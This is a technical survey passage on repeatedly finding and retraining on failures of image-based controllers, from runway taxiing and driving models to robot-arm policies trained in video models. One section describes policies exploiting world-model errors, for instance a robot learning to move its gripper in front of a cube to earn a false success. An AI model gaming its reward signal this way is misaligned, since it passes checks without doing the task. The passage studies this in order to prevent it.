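Engineers can force the cycle to end by ignoring very small violations. Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L$ when the input moves by one unit, and that the search reports only violations deeper than $\varepsilon$. Training has made $f$ non-negative at every earlier failure, so a new failure must be more than $\varepsilon/L$ away from each of them. Only finitely many such points fit into a bounded set. If the inputs form a box with $d$ sides of length 1, and the distance between two inputs is their largest difference on any side, there are at most

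$$\lceil L/\varepsilon \rceil^{\,d}$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a runway limit of 1.5 m, engineers could train and search against a limit of 1.4 m and accept overshoots of up to 0.1 m.

This standard argument doesn't settle the open question, because that question allows no tolerance. The argument also requires that $L$ stay bounded throughout training, that training remove every listed failure, and that the search never miss a violation deeper than $\varepsilon$. Even then, the number of rounds can be enormous. With $L/\varepsilon = 10$, the upper limit is 10,000 rounds for four inputs and $10^{40}$ for 40 inputs, such as four latent numbers at each of ten steps.

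### Worst failures compared with any failures

Boetius and colleagues also tested whether searching for the worst failure is worthwhile in practice. They used one verifier, a program that finds a failure whenever one exists, and either stopped it at the first failure or let it run until it found the worst one. They repaired networks that classify handwritten digits, advise aircraft on how to avoid each other, predict whether two particles will collide, and look up entries in a database.

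On the digit and aircraft networks, which were the largest, searching for the worst failure usually took fewer rounds but more time than stopping at the first failure. With a limit of three hours per repair, stopping at the first failure repaired every digit and aircraft network. Searching for the worst failure repaired 96% of the digit networks and 82.5% of the aircraft networks, and ran out of time on the rest. None of the failed repairs took unusually many rounds, so endless sequences like the one that stalls at 1/2 seem to be rare in practice.

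These networks are much easier to verify than a camera-based controller. The aircraft networks have five inputs, and each requirement for the digit network covered only small pixel changes to 25 images. Outputs did not affect later inputs in either case.

Most engineers will have to use a search that can miss failures. Boetius and colleagues also tested one, a fast search that follows the gradient of $f$. They began each repair with it and called the verifier only when it found no more failures. On the digit network, this was the quickest method in 70% of repairs, but the verifier often found further failures, so several more rounds followed. On the aircraft networks, the fast search generally found no failures, although all 34 networks violated their requirement, so an engineer using it alone would usually have stopped before making any repairs.

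### Old failures that come back

A cycle can also go on forever because it keeps fixing the same failures. Suppose a controller identifies anything brighter than a threshold $\theta$ as runway paint. At dusk, the paint has a brightness of 0.5 and the tarmac 0.1. In sunshine, the paint has a brightness of 0.9 and the pale concrete 0.4. Training on only one condition sets $\theta$ midway between the brightness of the paint and the ground in that condition.

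The first search finds failures at dusk, and training on them sets the threshold $\theta$ to 0.3. The controller then mistakes sunlit concrete for paint. The second search finds these errors, and training on them alone raises $\theta$ to 0.65, which is too high to detect paint at dusk. The third search finds the dusk failures again, and the cycle repeats. Training on both kinds of failure together sets $\theta$ between 0.4 and 0.5, which works in both conditions.

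Boetius and Leue describe the same problem in a method that trains two networks in turn. One is the controller, and the other is a safety critic, which predicts whether the controller will fail from a given state. If the critic trains only on the current controller's failures, it can forget those of the original controller. Training may then return the controller to its original parameters, because the critic now rates them as safe. They prevent this by keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data, but had not yet tested the method in experiments.

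Keeping all the failures helps only if one controller can handle all of them. If the sunlit concrete in the example had a brightness of 0.6, the threshold would have to be both above 0.6 and below 0.5, which is impossible, so the engineers would need a controller that also uses other features of the image. Wrong labels can cause the same problem. If two nearly identical images have the labels 1 m and 3 m, no network can fit both, so at least one remains a failure in every round.

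Even when a suitable controller exists, adding a failure to the training data doesn't guarantee that training will fix it. Clavière and colleagues began with 200 examples for the car and added 100 more from failures in each round. The newest failures made up a third of the data after the first round, but would make up less than 4% after the 25th. If all examples have equal weight, each new batch influences training less than the one before, so engineers may need to give recent failures more weight.

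### Retraining the generator between rounds

Engineers may want to improve the image generator during the cycle, for instance because they have new recordings or their validity checks have revealed an artifact. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a driving system in which driving failures and errors by the model that predicts future scenes both go back into the data loop. People review them and correct the annotations or rules responsible.

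Retraining the generator as well as the controller removes false failures at their source, but it also makes the rounds hard to compare. If the search finds fewer failures after both networks have changed, the controller may have improved, or the new generator may no longer produce the images that made the controller fail. Engineers can separate the two effects by testing the old and new controllers with both the old and new generators. The failure rates in this table are invented.

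| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 12% | 9% |
| New controller | 4% | 3% |

With either generator held fixed, the new controller fails a third as often as the old one. The failure rate falls from 12% with the old controller and generator to 3% with the new ones, but part of that fall comes from changing the generator, which alone lowers the old controller's rate to 9%.

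A latent code that produced dusk in the old generator may produce noon in the new one. Engineers should therefore store the failure images and labels along with the codes, and keep a copy of the old generator so that they can rerun old failures in a closed loop. If the new generator was meant to correct an artifact, they also need to recheck the stored images, since the training data may still contain failures caused by that artifact.

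The termination proofs assume that the requirement and the set of possible inputs stay the same, so they do not apply if the generator changes between rounds. Even a linear controller could then face new constraints in every round. It is simpler to keep the generator fixed for several rounds, replace it if necessary, and then restart the round count.

Training time is another reason to retrain the generator rarely. In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) needed 72 hours on eight processors to train a video generator with 1.1 billion parameters, but only four seconds to generate an example with it. They describe a repeated cycle that updates the driving model but not the generator.

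### Experiments with several rounds

Neither Fremont and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on failures for more than one round, so evidence about repeated search and retraining has to come from other systems.

Clavière and colleagues studied repeated search and retraining most directly. In each round, they searched for runs in which the vehicle left its safe region or made no progress. They then used a model predictive controller to calculate the correct action for states along those runs, added the results to all earlier data, and retrained the controller. They tried 25 paths for the car and 25 for the quadrotor, and stopped when the search found no failures or after 25 rounds.

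The search stopped finding failures in 44 of the 50 cases. This took one or two rounds in 26 of those cases and more than five rounds in only four. In the other six cases, five with the car and one with the quadrotor, the search was still finding failures after 25 rounds.

The unfinished cases suggest that a small network may be unable to handle all the failures at once. Clavière and colleagues chose the network sizes at random and did not analyse their effect, but they list the size for every case. Nine of the 25 car networks had only three or four neurons in the first layer. Five of these never finished, and the others needed 3, 4, 12 and 21 rounds. All 16 networks with a wider first layer finished, 14 of them within three rounds. The unfinished quadrotor network was one of the largest, but its path had a curve twice as sharp as any other, which may be why it did not finish.

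Ross and colleagues' racing kart, which steered from images, also stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of retraining, although the new training data came from the kart's own driving rather than from a search.

Luo and colleagues' experiment combines camera images, targeted failures and a sealed test set. The table gives the collision-free rate after each round for their three driving models. Only LAW is not built on a vision-language model.

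| Round | ReCogDrive | AutoVLA | LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.390 | 0.261 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.396 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.519 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.751 | 0.544 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 0.746 | 0.578 | 0.795 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.579 | 0.791 |

LAW's initial score was high because it braked in every scene, including those without a pedestrian. One round of retraining raised its progress in scenes without a pedestrian from 0.113 to 0.876, so its driving clearly improved even though its collision-free rate fell.

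The collision-free rate of all three models levelled off well below 1. ReCogDrive gained 28 percentage points in the first round and 10 in the next four combined. AutoVLA gained only 0.1 percentage points in the last round and was still below 0.6. Some of the remaining failures were of a kind that further rounds did not fix. ReCogDrive's score for braking once the pedestrian appeared rose from 0.045 to 0.190 in the first round and was 0.185 after the fifth.

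The result of a single round can also be misleading. When Luo and colleagues trained the original ReCogDrive to stop at stop signs, the share of correct stops after each of four rounds was 0.422, 0.659, 0.457 and 0.667. Judged by the third round alone, the method would have seemed to be failing. In another experiment, they taught stop signs to the model that had already learned to avoid pedestrians. Its collision-free rate with pedestrians fell from 0.765 to 0.669 after two rounds and partly recovered to 0.733 after four, so a skill learned in one series of rounds can weaken during a later series.

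Ma, Zhou and colleagues' system, CorrectAD, comes closer to retraining on failures found with an image generator, though it does not search latent codes. It uses a vision-language model to describe why a planned path led to a collision, picks similar scene layouts from the training set, and generates videos of them with a diffusion model. They ran three rounds and tested the driving model on real recordings from nuScenes after each. The collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.31% for the original model to 0.26%, 0.22% and 0.19%. The average distance from the recorded path was 1.03 m for the original model and 1.06, 1.04 and 0.98 m after the three rounds, so it was slightly worse than the original until the third round.

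These results suggest that repetition helps, but the differences are small. The test set contains 150 scenes of 20 seconds. If the model plans a path every half second, it plans about 6,000 paths, and the fall from 0.22% to 0.19% is about two fewer collisions. The test used fixed recordings, so it doesn't show whether the car would drive more safely in a closed loop. Ma, Zhou and colleagues ran out of time after three rounds, while both measures were still improving.

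### When to stop

Dreossi and colleagues propose repeating the cycle until the network reaches the desired accuracy, while Clavière and colleagues stop when the search finds nothing. Each rule has a gap that the other can partly fill. Random tests can miss rare failures, and a search can miss whole regions. A practical rule combines them:

1. Before the first round, set a target failure rate and a maximum number of rounds.
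2. After each round, test the new controller in closed loop on fresh random states and latent codes, and on fresh conditions rendered independently of the generator.
3. Search for failures, group them by type, and count the types that no earlier round produced. Rerun the old failures too.
4. Stop when both random tests meet the target, two searches in a row have found no new type, and no old failure has returned. Then run the held-out test.
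5. If the maximum number of rounds is up, or if the failure rate has levelled off while the same types keep appearing, stop retraining and look for another cause.

The random tests need more runs than a single test would, because every round gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass by luck. If a controller's failure rate stays exactly at the target, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it, the chance that it passes at least one of ten tests is about 40%. Engineers can keep the total chance at or below 5% by allowing each of $K$ planned tests only $0.05/K$. If a test passes only when it produces no failures, the number of runs needed for a target rate $p$ is

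$$n \approx \frac{\ln(20K)}{p}.$$

A target of 1 in 1,000 with ten planned rounds requires about 5,300 runs per round, compared with 3,000 for a single test. The samples must be new each round, because otherwise a controller can improve on the test without improving elsewhere.

Engineers can count types of failure with what Dreossi and colleagues call an error table, in which each row is a failure and each column is a feature, such as the car model, the surroundings or the brightness. For a runway, the columns could be the time of day, the cloud cover, the position along the runway and the side on which the aircraft left it. Latent codes lack such descriptions, so engineers would have to add them by inspecting the images or by grouping images with similar features. *SPHINX* (2026) describes a cycle that produces new descriptions of a driving model's failures after each retraining and uses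 them to generate the next scenes. Comparing these descriptions between rounds would show whether the failures are new.

The random tests can also indicate whether failure types are still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the chance that the next random failure will be a new type. It divides the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of failures. If random tests produce 40 failures and two types occur once each, the chance is about 5%. The estimate doesn't work for failures from a directed search, which may return the same type many times because it started near that type.

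If the same types of failure keep coming back after retraining, the likely causes are a network that is too small, contradictory labels, or images that don't contain the information the controller needs, as at TaxiNet's runway intersection. Adding more failures of the same kind to the training data would not fix any of these.

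## Retraining large robot policies on generated failures

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that receive camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and output the arm's movements. Researchers call such a network a policy. Like TaxiNet, it is an image-based controller, but a position and a heading are not enough to describe what its camera sees, so engineers need different ways to generate failures and obtain the correct actions for retraining.

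### No short description of the state

The state of a table top includes the position and shape of every object, the gripper's hold on the cup and the folds of a towel. Researchers therefore start from recorded images. An image editor takes a real photograph and a written request, such as to make the table blue, and returns an altered photograph. A video model, often called a world model, takes recent camera images and the robot's next actions and predicts the images that follow. With a video model $M$, one step of the closed loop is

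$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim M(o_0, \dots, o_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a_t$ the action.

The video model replaces both the image generator and the equation of motion, so it can get the physics wrong as well as the images. When the taxiing generator draws a flawed runway, the equations still move the aircraft correctly for the steering angle the controller chooses. But a video model can show a gripper lifting a cup that the real gripper would have missed. It also uses its predicted images as input for the next step, so a small early error can grow.

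Labels also take more work to produce, because a failed grasp needs a whole sequence of movements that would have succeeded, rather than one position per image. Real test runs are also slow. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLAW* that someone has to watch the robot during each run and reset the scene afterwards.

### Test scenes chosen in the policy's own latent space

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures in a simulator and turns them into new demonstrations. It compares scenes in the policy's latent space. The policy combines the image and the instruction into a list of numbers just before the layers that choose the action, and these lists are what the method compares. Unlike an image generator's latent code, a new list cannot be decoded into an image, and all the images come from the simulator.

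Their program starts from random scenes made by VLATest, an existing testing tool. For each scene $x$, it finds the training examples $x_j$ with the most similar lists and compares the policy's action $\hat a$ with the demonstrated actions $a_j$. For policies with continuous actions, the score is

$$U(x) = -\log\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\lVert \hat a - a_j\rVert^2/\gamma}}{\sum_j w_j} + \epsilon\right), \qquad w_j = e^{-d(x,x_j)/\tau},$$

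where $d$ is the distance between two lists, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are scale settings, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The program keeps the scenes with the highest scores. It then removes scenes that lie close to one another, since they probably expose the same weakness.

The score doesn't quite measure how far a scene lies from the training data, although Liao and colleagues present it that way. If every neighbour were farther away by the same amount, all the weights $w_j$ would shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the formula. A scene unlike anything in the training data therefore gets a low score if the policy's action agrees with the actions of its distant neighbours.

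The selected scenes caused only slightly more failures than random ones. For two policies, OpenVLA and RT-1-X, VLATest's random scenes caused 669 failures in 800 runs, and the selected scenes caused 723. The difference in variety was larger. On a measure of how many different movements the tests cover, the selected scenes scored 82.7%, compared with 63.8% for the random scenes.

An agent built on the language model GPT-5-mini then tries to repair each failed run. It describes what went wrong and assembles a new attempt from 16 prepared skills, such as locating the object again, approaching from another direction or changing the gripper's width. Conventional software computes the joint movements, and the simulator checks whether the task succeeded. If the attempt fails, the agent tries again using a description of the new failure. Only successful attempts enter the training data, so the policy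 doesn't learn from repairs that failed because of a wrong diagnosis. Liao and colleagues fine-tune the policy on these successful attempts together with its original data.

The policies were tested on four tasks: picking up an object, moving it next to another, placing it on another, and placing it inside another. The table gives the number of successful runs.

| Policy | Where tested | Before retraining | After retraining |
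|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | Simulator | 38 of 400 | 214 of 400 |
| OpenVLA | Simulator | 39 of 400 | 233 of 400 |
| π0.5 | Simulator | 15 of 400 | 236 of 400 |
| π0.5 | Franka robot arm | 0 of 80 | 46 of 80 |

In the simulator, Liao and colleagues generated 1,200 new scenes to test the retrained policies but did not run the original policies on them. If the new scenes were ordinary random ones, the original RT-1-X and OpenVLA would probably have succeeded in about 16% of them instead of 10%, and their average gain from retraining would be about 40 percentage points instead of 46. Liao and colleagues also repeated each remaining failure five times but did not explain how the repeats affected the count.

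The robot result is more convincing because both versions of π0.5 were tested on the same 80 scenes, rebuilt on a real table to match simulated layouts. But the original version may have failed all 80 times because the arm, camera and table differed from those in its training data, in which case any successful demonstrations from the matching simulator might have helped. Liao and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on an equal number of demonstrations from ordinary scenes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from targeting failures.

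### Generated failures as a guide to real data collection

Engineers can also use generated images only to find conditions where a policy does poorly, then record real demonstrations in those conditions. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues did this with a robot that grasps objects in *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025). The robot's policies learned from more than 3,000 real demonstrations and succeeded in about 65% of runs under ordinary conditions. These policies take no language instruction because an operator marks the target object in the image.

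Majumdar and colleagues chose 12 changes to the scene, including coloured light, a different table colour, additional objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. The image editor Imagen 3 applied each change to photographs from the start of ordinary runs. It made four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model picked the best one or rejected them all.

They then measured how unfamiliar each edited image was to the policy, using its average distance to the nearest ordinary images in the policy's latent space. They set a threshold on this distance so that the share of ordinary images above it equalled the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35%. The predicted success rate under a change $f$ is

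$$\hat R_f = 1 - \frac{\text{edited images above the threshold}}{\text{all edited images}}.$$

For example, if 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 20%. The method assumes that the share of unfamiliar images equals the share of failed runs. The threshold makes this true for ordinary conditions, but only robot trials can show whether it holds for other conditions.

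Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 such trials, at least 20 for each policy and condition. The average difference between predicted and measured success rates was 0.10 for a policy that combines a learned network with a motion planner, and 0.19 for one without the planner. They consider even 0.19 to be roughly within the noise of 20 trials. But chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.09, so the predictions for the second policy were clearly imperfect. The method predicted the order of the conditions more reliably, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 for the two policies. For instance, it correctly predicted that changing the table height would lower the success rate far more than having a person stand nearby.

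The image editor was probably not the main source of error. When Majumdar and colleagues applied the same method to real photographs of the changed scenes, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no lower than with edited images. They had only about 20 real photographs per condition, compared with 100 edited images, which made the predictions from real photographs noisier.

For retraining, they picked the three conditions in which the policy with the planner was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue table and the changed table height. They recorded about 100 real demonstrations in each, which took about an hour per condition, and fine-tuned the policy on batches of 80% old and 20% new data. Success rates on the robot rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in these conditions, and by a factor of 2 to 5 under other light and table colours, for which there were no new demonstrations.

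These factors are imprecise because they start from low success rates. A policy that improves from 2 to 14 successes in 20 runs succeeds seven times as often, but with one more success at the start, the factor would be less than five. Majumdar and colleagues also did not retrain a policy on 300 more ordinary demonstrations for comparison. Performance improved in ordinary conditions as well, so part of the gain may come from more data and training.

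This approach keeps generated images out of the training data. The edited images had visible flaws. Coloured light did not change the shadows, and the editor treated the overhead and wrist cameras separately, so an added object could differ in shape or position between views. A policy trained on these images could have learned the generator's errors. When the images only guide data collection, a flawed edit can at worst lead engineers to spend an hour on a harmless condition or overlook a harmful one. The new labels are also reliable because the real arm carried out the recorded movements.

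The method requires engineers to create each condition, which is easy for a blue lamp but hard for a child running in front of a car. It also tests only the changes that engineers think of, and it can't reveal weaknesses to invisible changes, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Even when the method predicts a weakness, more data may not help, as the TaxiNet experiments at the runway intersection showed.

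### Practising inside a video model

Other researchers train the policy in a video model. The policy starts from a recorded image and acts on generated ones until the run ends, and a neural network then classifies the run as a success or failure. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses a vision-language model for this. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the video model to output the classification along with the images.

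Reinforcement learning then makes the actions of successful runs more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares a group of runs that start from the same image. If $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the actions of run $i$ receive the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}.$$

If two of eight runs succeed, each success has a weight of 1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. The policy can therefore learn from failures without anyone supplying the correct actions, as long as the runs are correctly judged as successes or failures.

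The table gives success rates on real robots before and after such training. The starting policies had learned by imitating demonstrations. The first three rows come from *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and each is an average over three tasks with 30 runs per task.

| Study | Robot and task | Before | After | Runs per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 80.0% | 90 |
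| Jiang and colleagues | Piper arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 28.9% | 90 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Piper arm, three tasks, π0.5 policy | 34.4% | 56.7% | 90 |
| Liu and colleagues | Franka arm, placing a cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 30 |
| Liu and colleagues | Franka arm, pushing a cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 30 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the average gains over three tasks, although the second gain is only about twice its standard error. Chance could explain some results for single tasks. In pushing the cube, for example, successes rose from 8 to 12 in 30 runs. In another study with real robots, *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the average success rate over four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1% after reinforcement learning with feedback from a video model. The best comparison policy reached 61.4%.

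The robot results in the table don't show whether training the video model was the best use of the data. The model learned from recorded runs that included failures, and neither Jiang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested it on a robot against a policy given the same number of extra ordinary demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues compared methods given equal amounts of data in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, allowing each method 2,500 simulator runs per group of tasks. Starting from a policy with an average success rate of 40.5%, reinforcement learning directly on those runs reached 44.6%, an earlier method that used the runs to train a video model reached 50.9%, and Jiang and colleagues' method reached 69.5%. Starting from a better policy, at 88.1%, the three methods reached 89.7%, 92.4% and 96.0%, respectively. A video model can generate many more practice runs than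 it learned from, which probably explains much of the advantage when data are scarce. The comparison did not include imitation learning on the successful runs among the 2,500, which would have been a simpler use of the same data.

### How policies exploit the model's errors

In a search for failures, image artifacts cause trouble when they make a good controller fail. A policy that practises in a video model has the opposite problem, because training rewards any action that leads to a generated success, even a false one. Liu and colleagues observed this when their robot learned to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round, the policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the video model did not accurately predict the result of that movement.

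Even a fairly accurate model can reward many false successes if the policy usually fails. In the cube task, the model's verdict matched the real outcome in 78% of test cases. If it is wrong equally often about successes and failures, and the policy really succeeds in 26.7% of runs, the share of false successes among the rewarded runs is

$$\frac{0.733 \times 0.22}{0.733 \times 0.22 + 0.267 \times 0.78} \approx 44\%.$$

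Video models tend to wrongly show success because they have mostly learned from successful demonstrations. Guo and colleagues give this as a reason for collecting failed runs. Liu and colleagues added near misses to the training data, such as a gripper closing just beside the cup. Without them, the share of generated videos with the correct outcome fell from 92% to 60% and from 90% to 66% on two simulated tasks, and from 90% to 54% in the real-robot test.

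*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of the problem. A model is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. In terms of failure rates, retraining exploits the generator when

$$R_g(\theta') < R_g(\theta) \quad\text{but}\quad R_h(\theta') > R_h(\theta).$$

Exploitation is the most harmful form of fitting the generator. The paper proves that it is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For a weaker definition of exploitation, the paper derives a safe horizon, a run length within which engineers can avoid the problem.

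Shorter runs also help. Jiang and colleagues start some practice runs shortly before the point where the original policy usually fails, using recorded images for everything before the start, so the video model has to predict only the critical part of the task. In LIBERO, this raised the average success rate on two groups of tasks from 79.7% to 82.5%. Liu and colleagues found that their generated videos degraded severely after about 300 images, and they left longer tasks for future work.

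Researchers can also give unreliable generated runs less weight during training. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a separate network that estimates how reliable each run is. The method did better than existing ones in LIBERO. But the network learns from hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, so a policy could still exploit errors that those signs don't cover.

### Updating the model with real runs

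As the policy improves, it starts to act in ways that the video model has not learned to predict. Jiang and colleagues found that the policy's success rate kept rising in the video model but lagged behind in the actual test environment. The gap narrowed after they trained the video model on new runs by the improved policy.

To find out whether this was just the effect of more data, Jiang and colleagues compared equal numbers of added runs in LIBERO. With a video model trained on 1,500 runs by the original policy, the average success rate on two groups of tasks was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 runs by the original policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Runs that matched the improved policy's behaviour therefore gained 5 percentage points over runs by the original policy, although only in simulation.

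Liu and colleagues repeated the cycle on a real robot. After the first round, they recorded new successes and near misses by the improved policy and added them to the video model's training data. The success rate then rose from 36.7 to 50.0% for placing the cup and from 40.0 to 53.3% for pushing the cube. The policy no longer moved in front of the cube. In each round, reinforcement learning started again from the original policy, so longer training of the same policy cannot explain the second gain. If the second round also used 30 runs per task, each gain is only four more successes, which could be chance. Liu and colleagues did not test whether adding as many new runs by the original policy would have helped as much. Two rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would level off, as it did for Luo and colleagues' driving models.

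Guo and colleagues run the policy on a real robot and train the video model on every run, including the failures, along with its earlier training data. The policy then practises in the updated video model, and a vision-language model picks out the runs that appear to have succeeded. The policy learns only from these runs and the real successes, so the failures improve the video model without becoming examples for the policy to imitate.

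Guo and colleagues tested this on tasks such as stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping peanuts into a bowl. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. They attribute 11.6 of those points to the generated runs, so most of the improvement came without training the policy on generated runs. The 11.6 points are a better estimate of what the video model added, but they don't show whether recording more real runs would have achieved the same.
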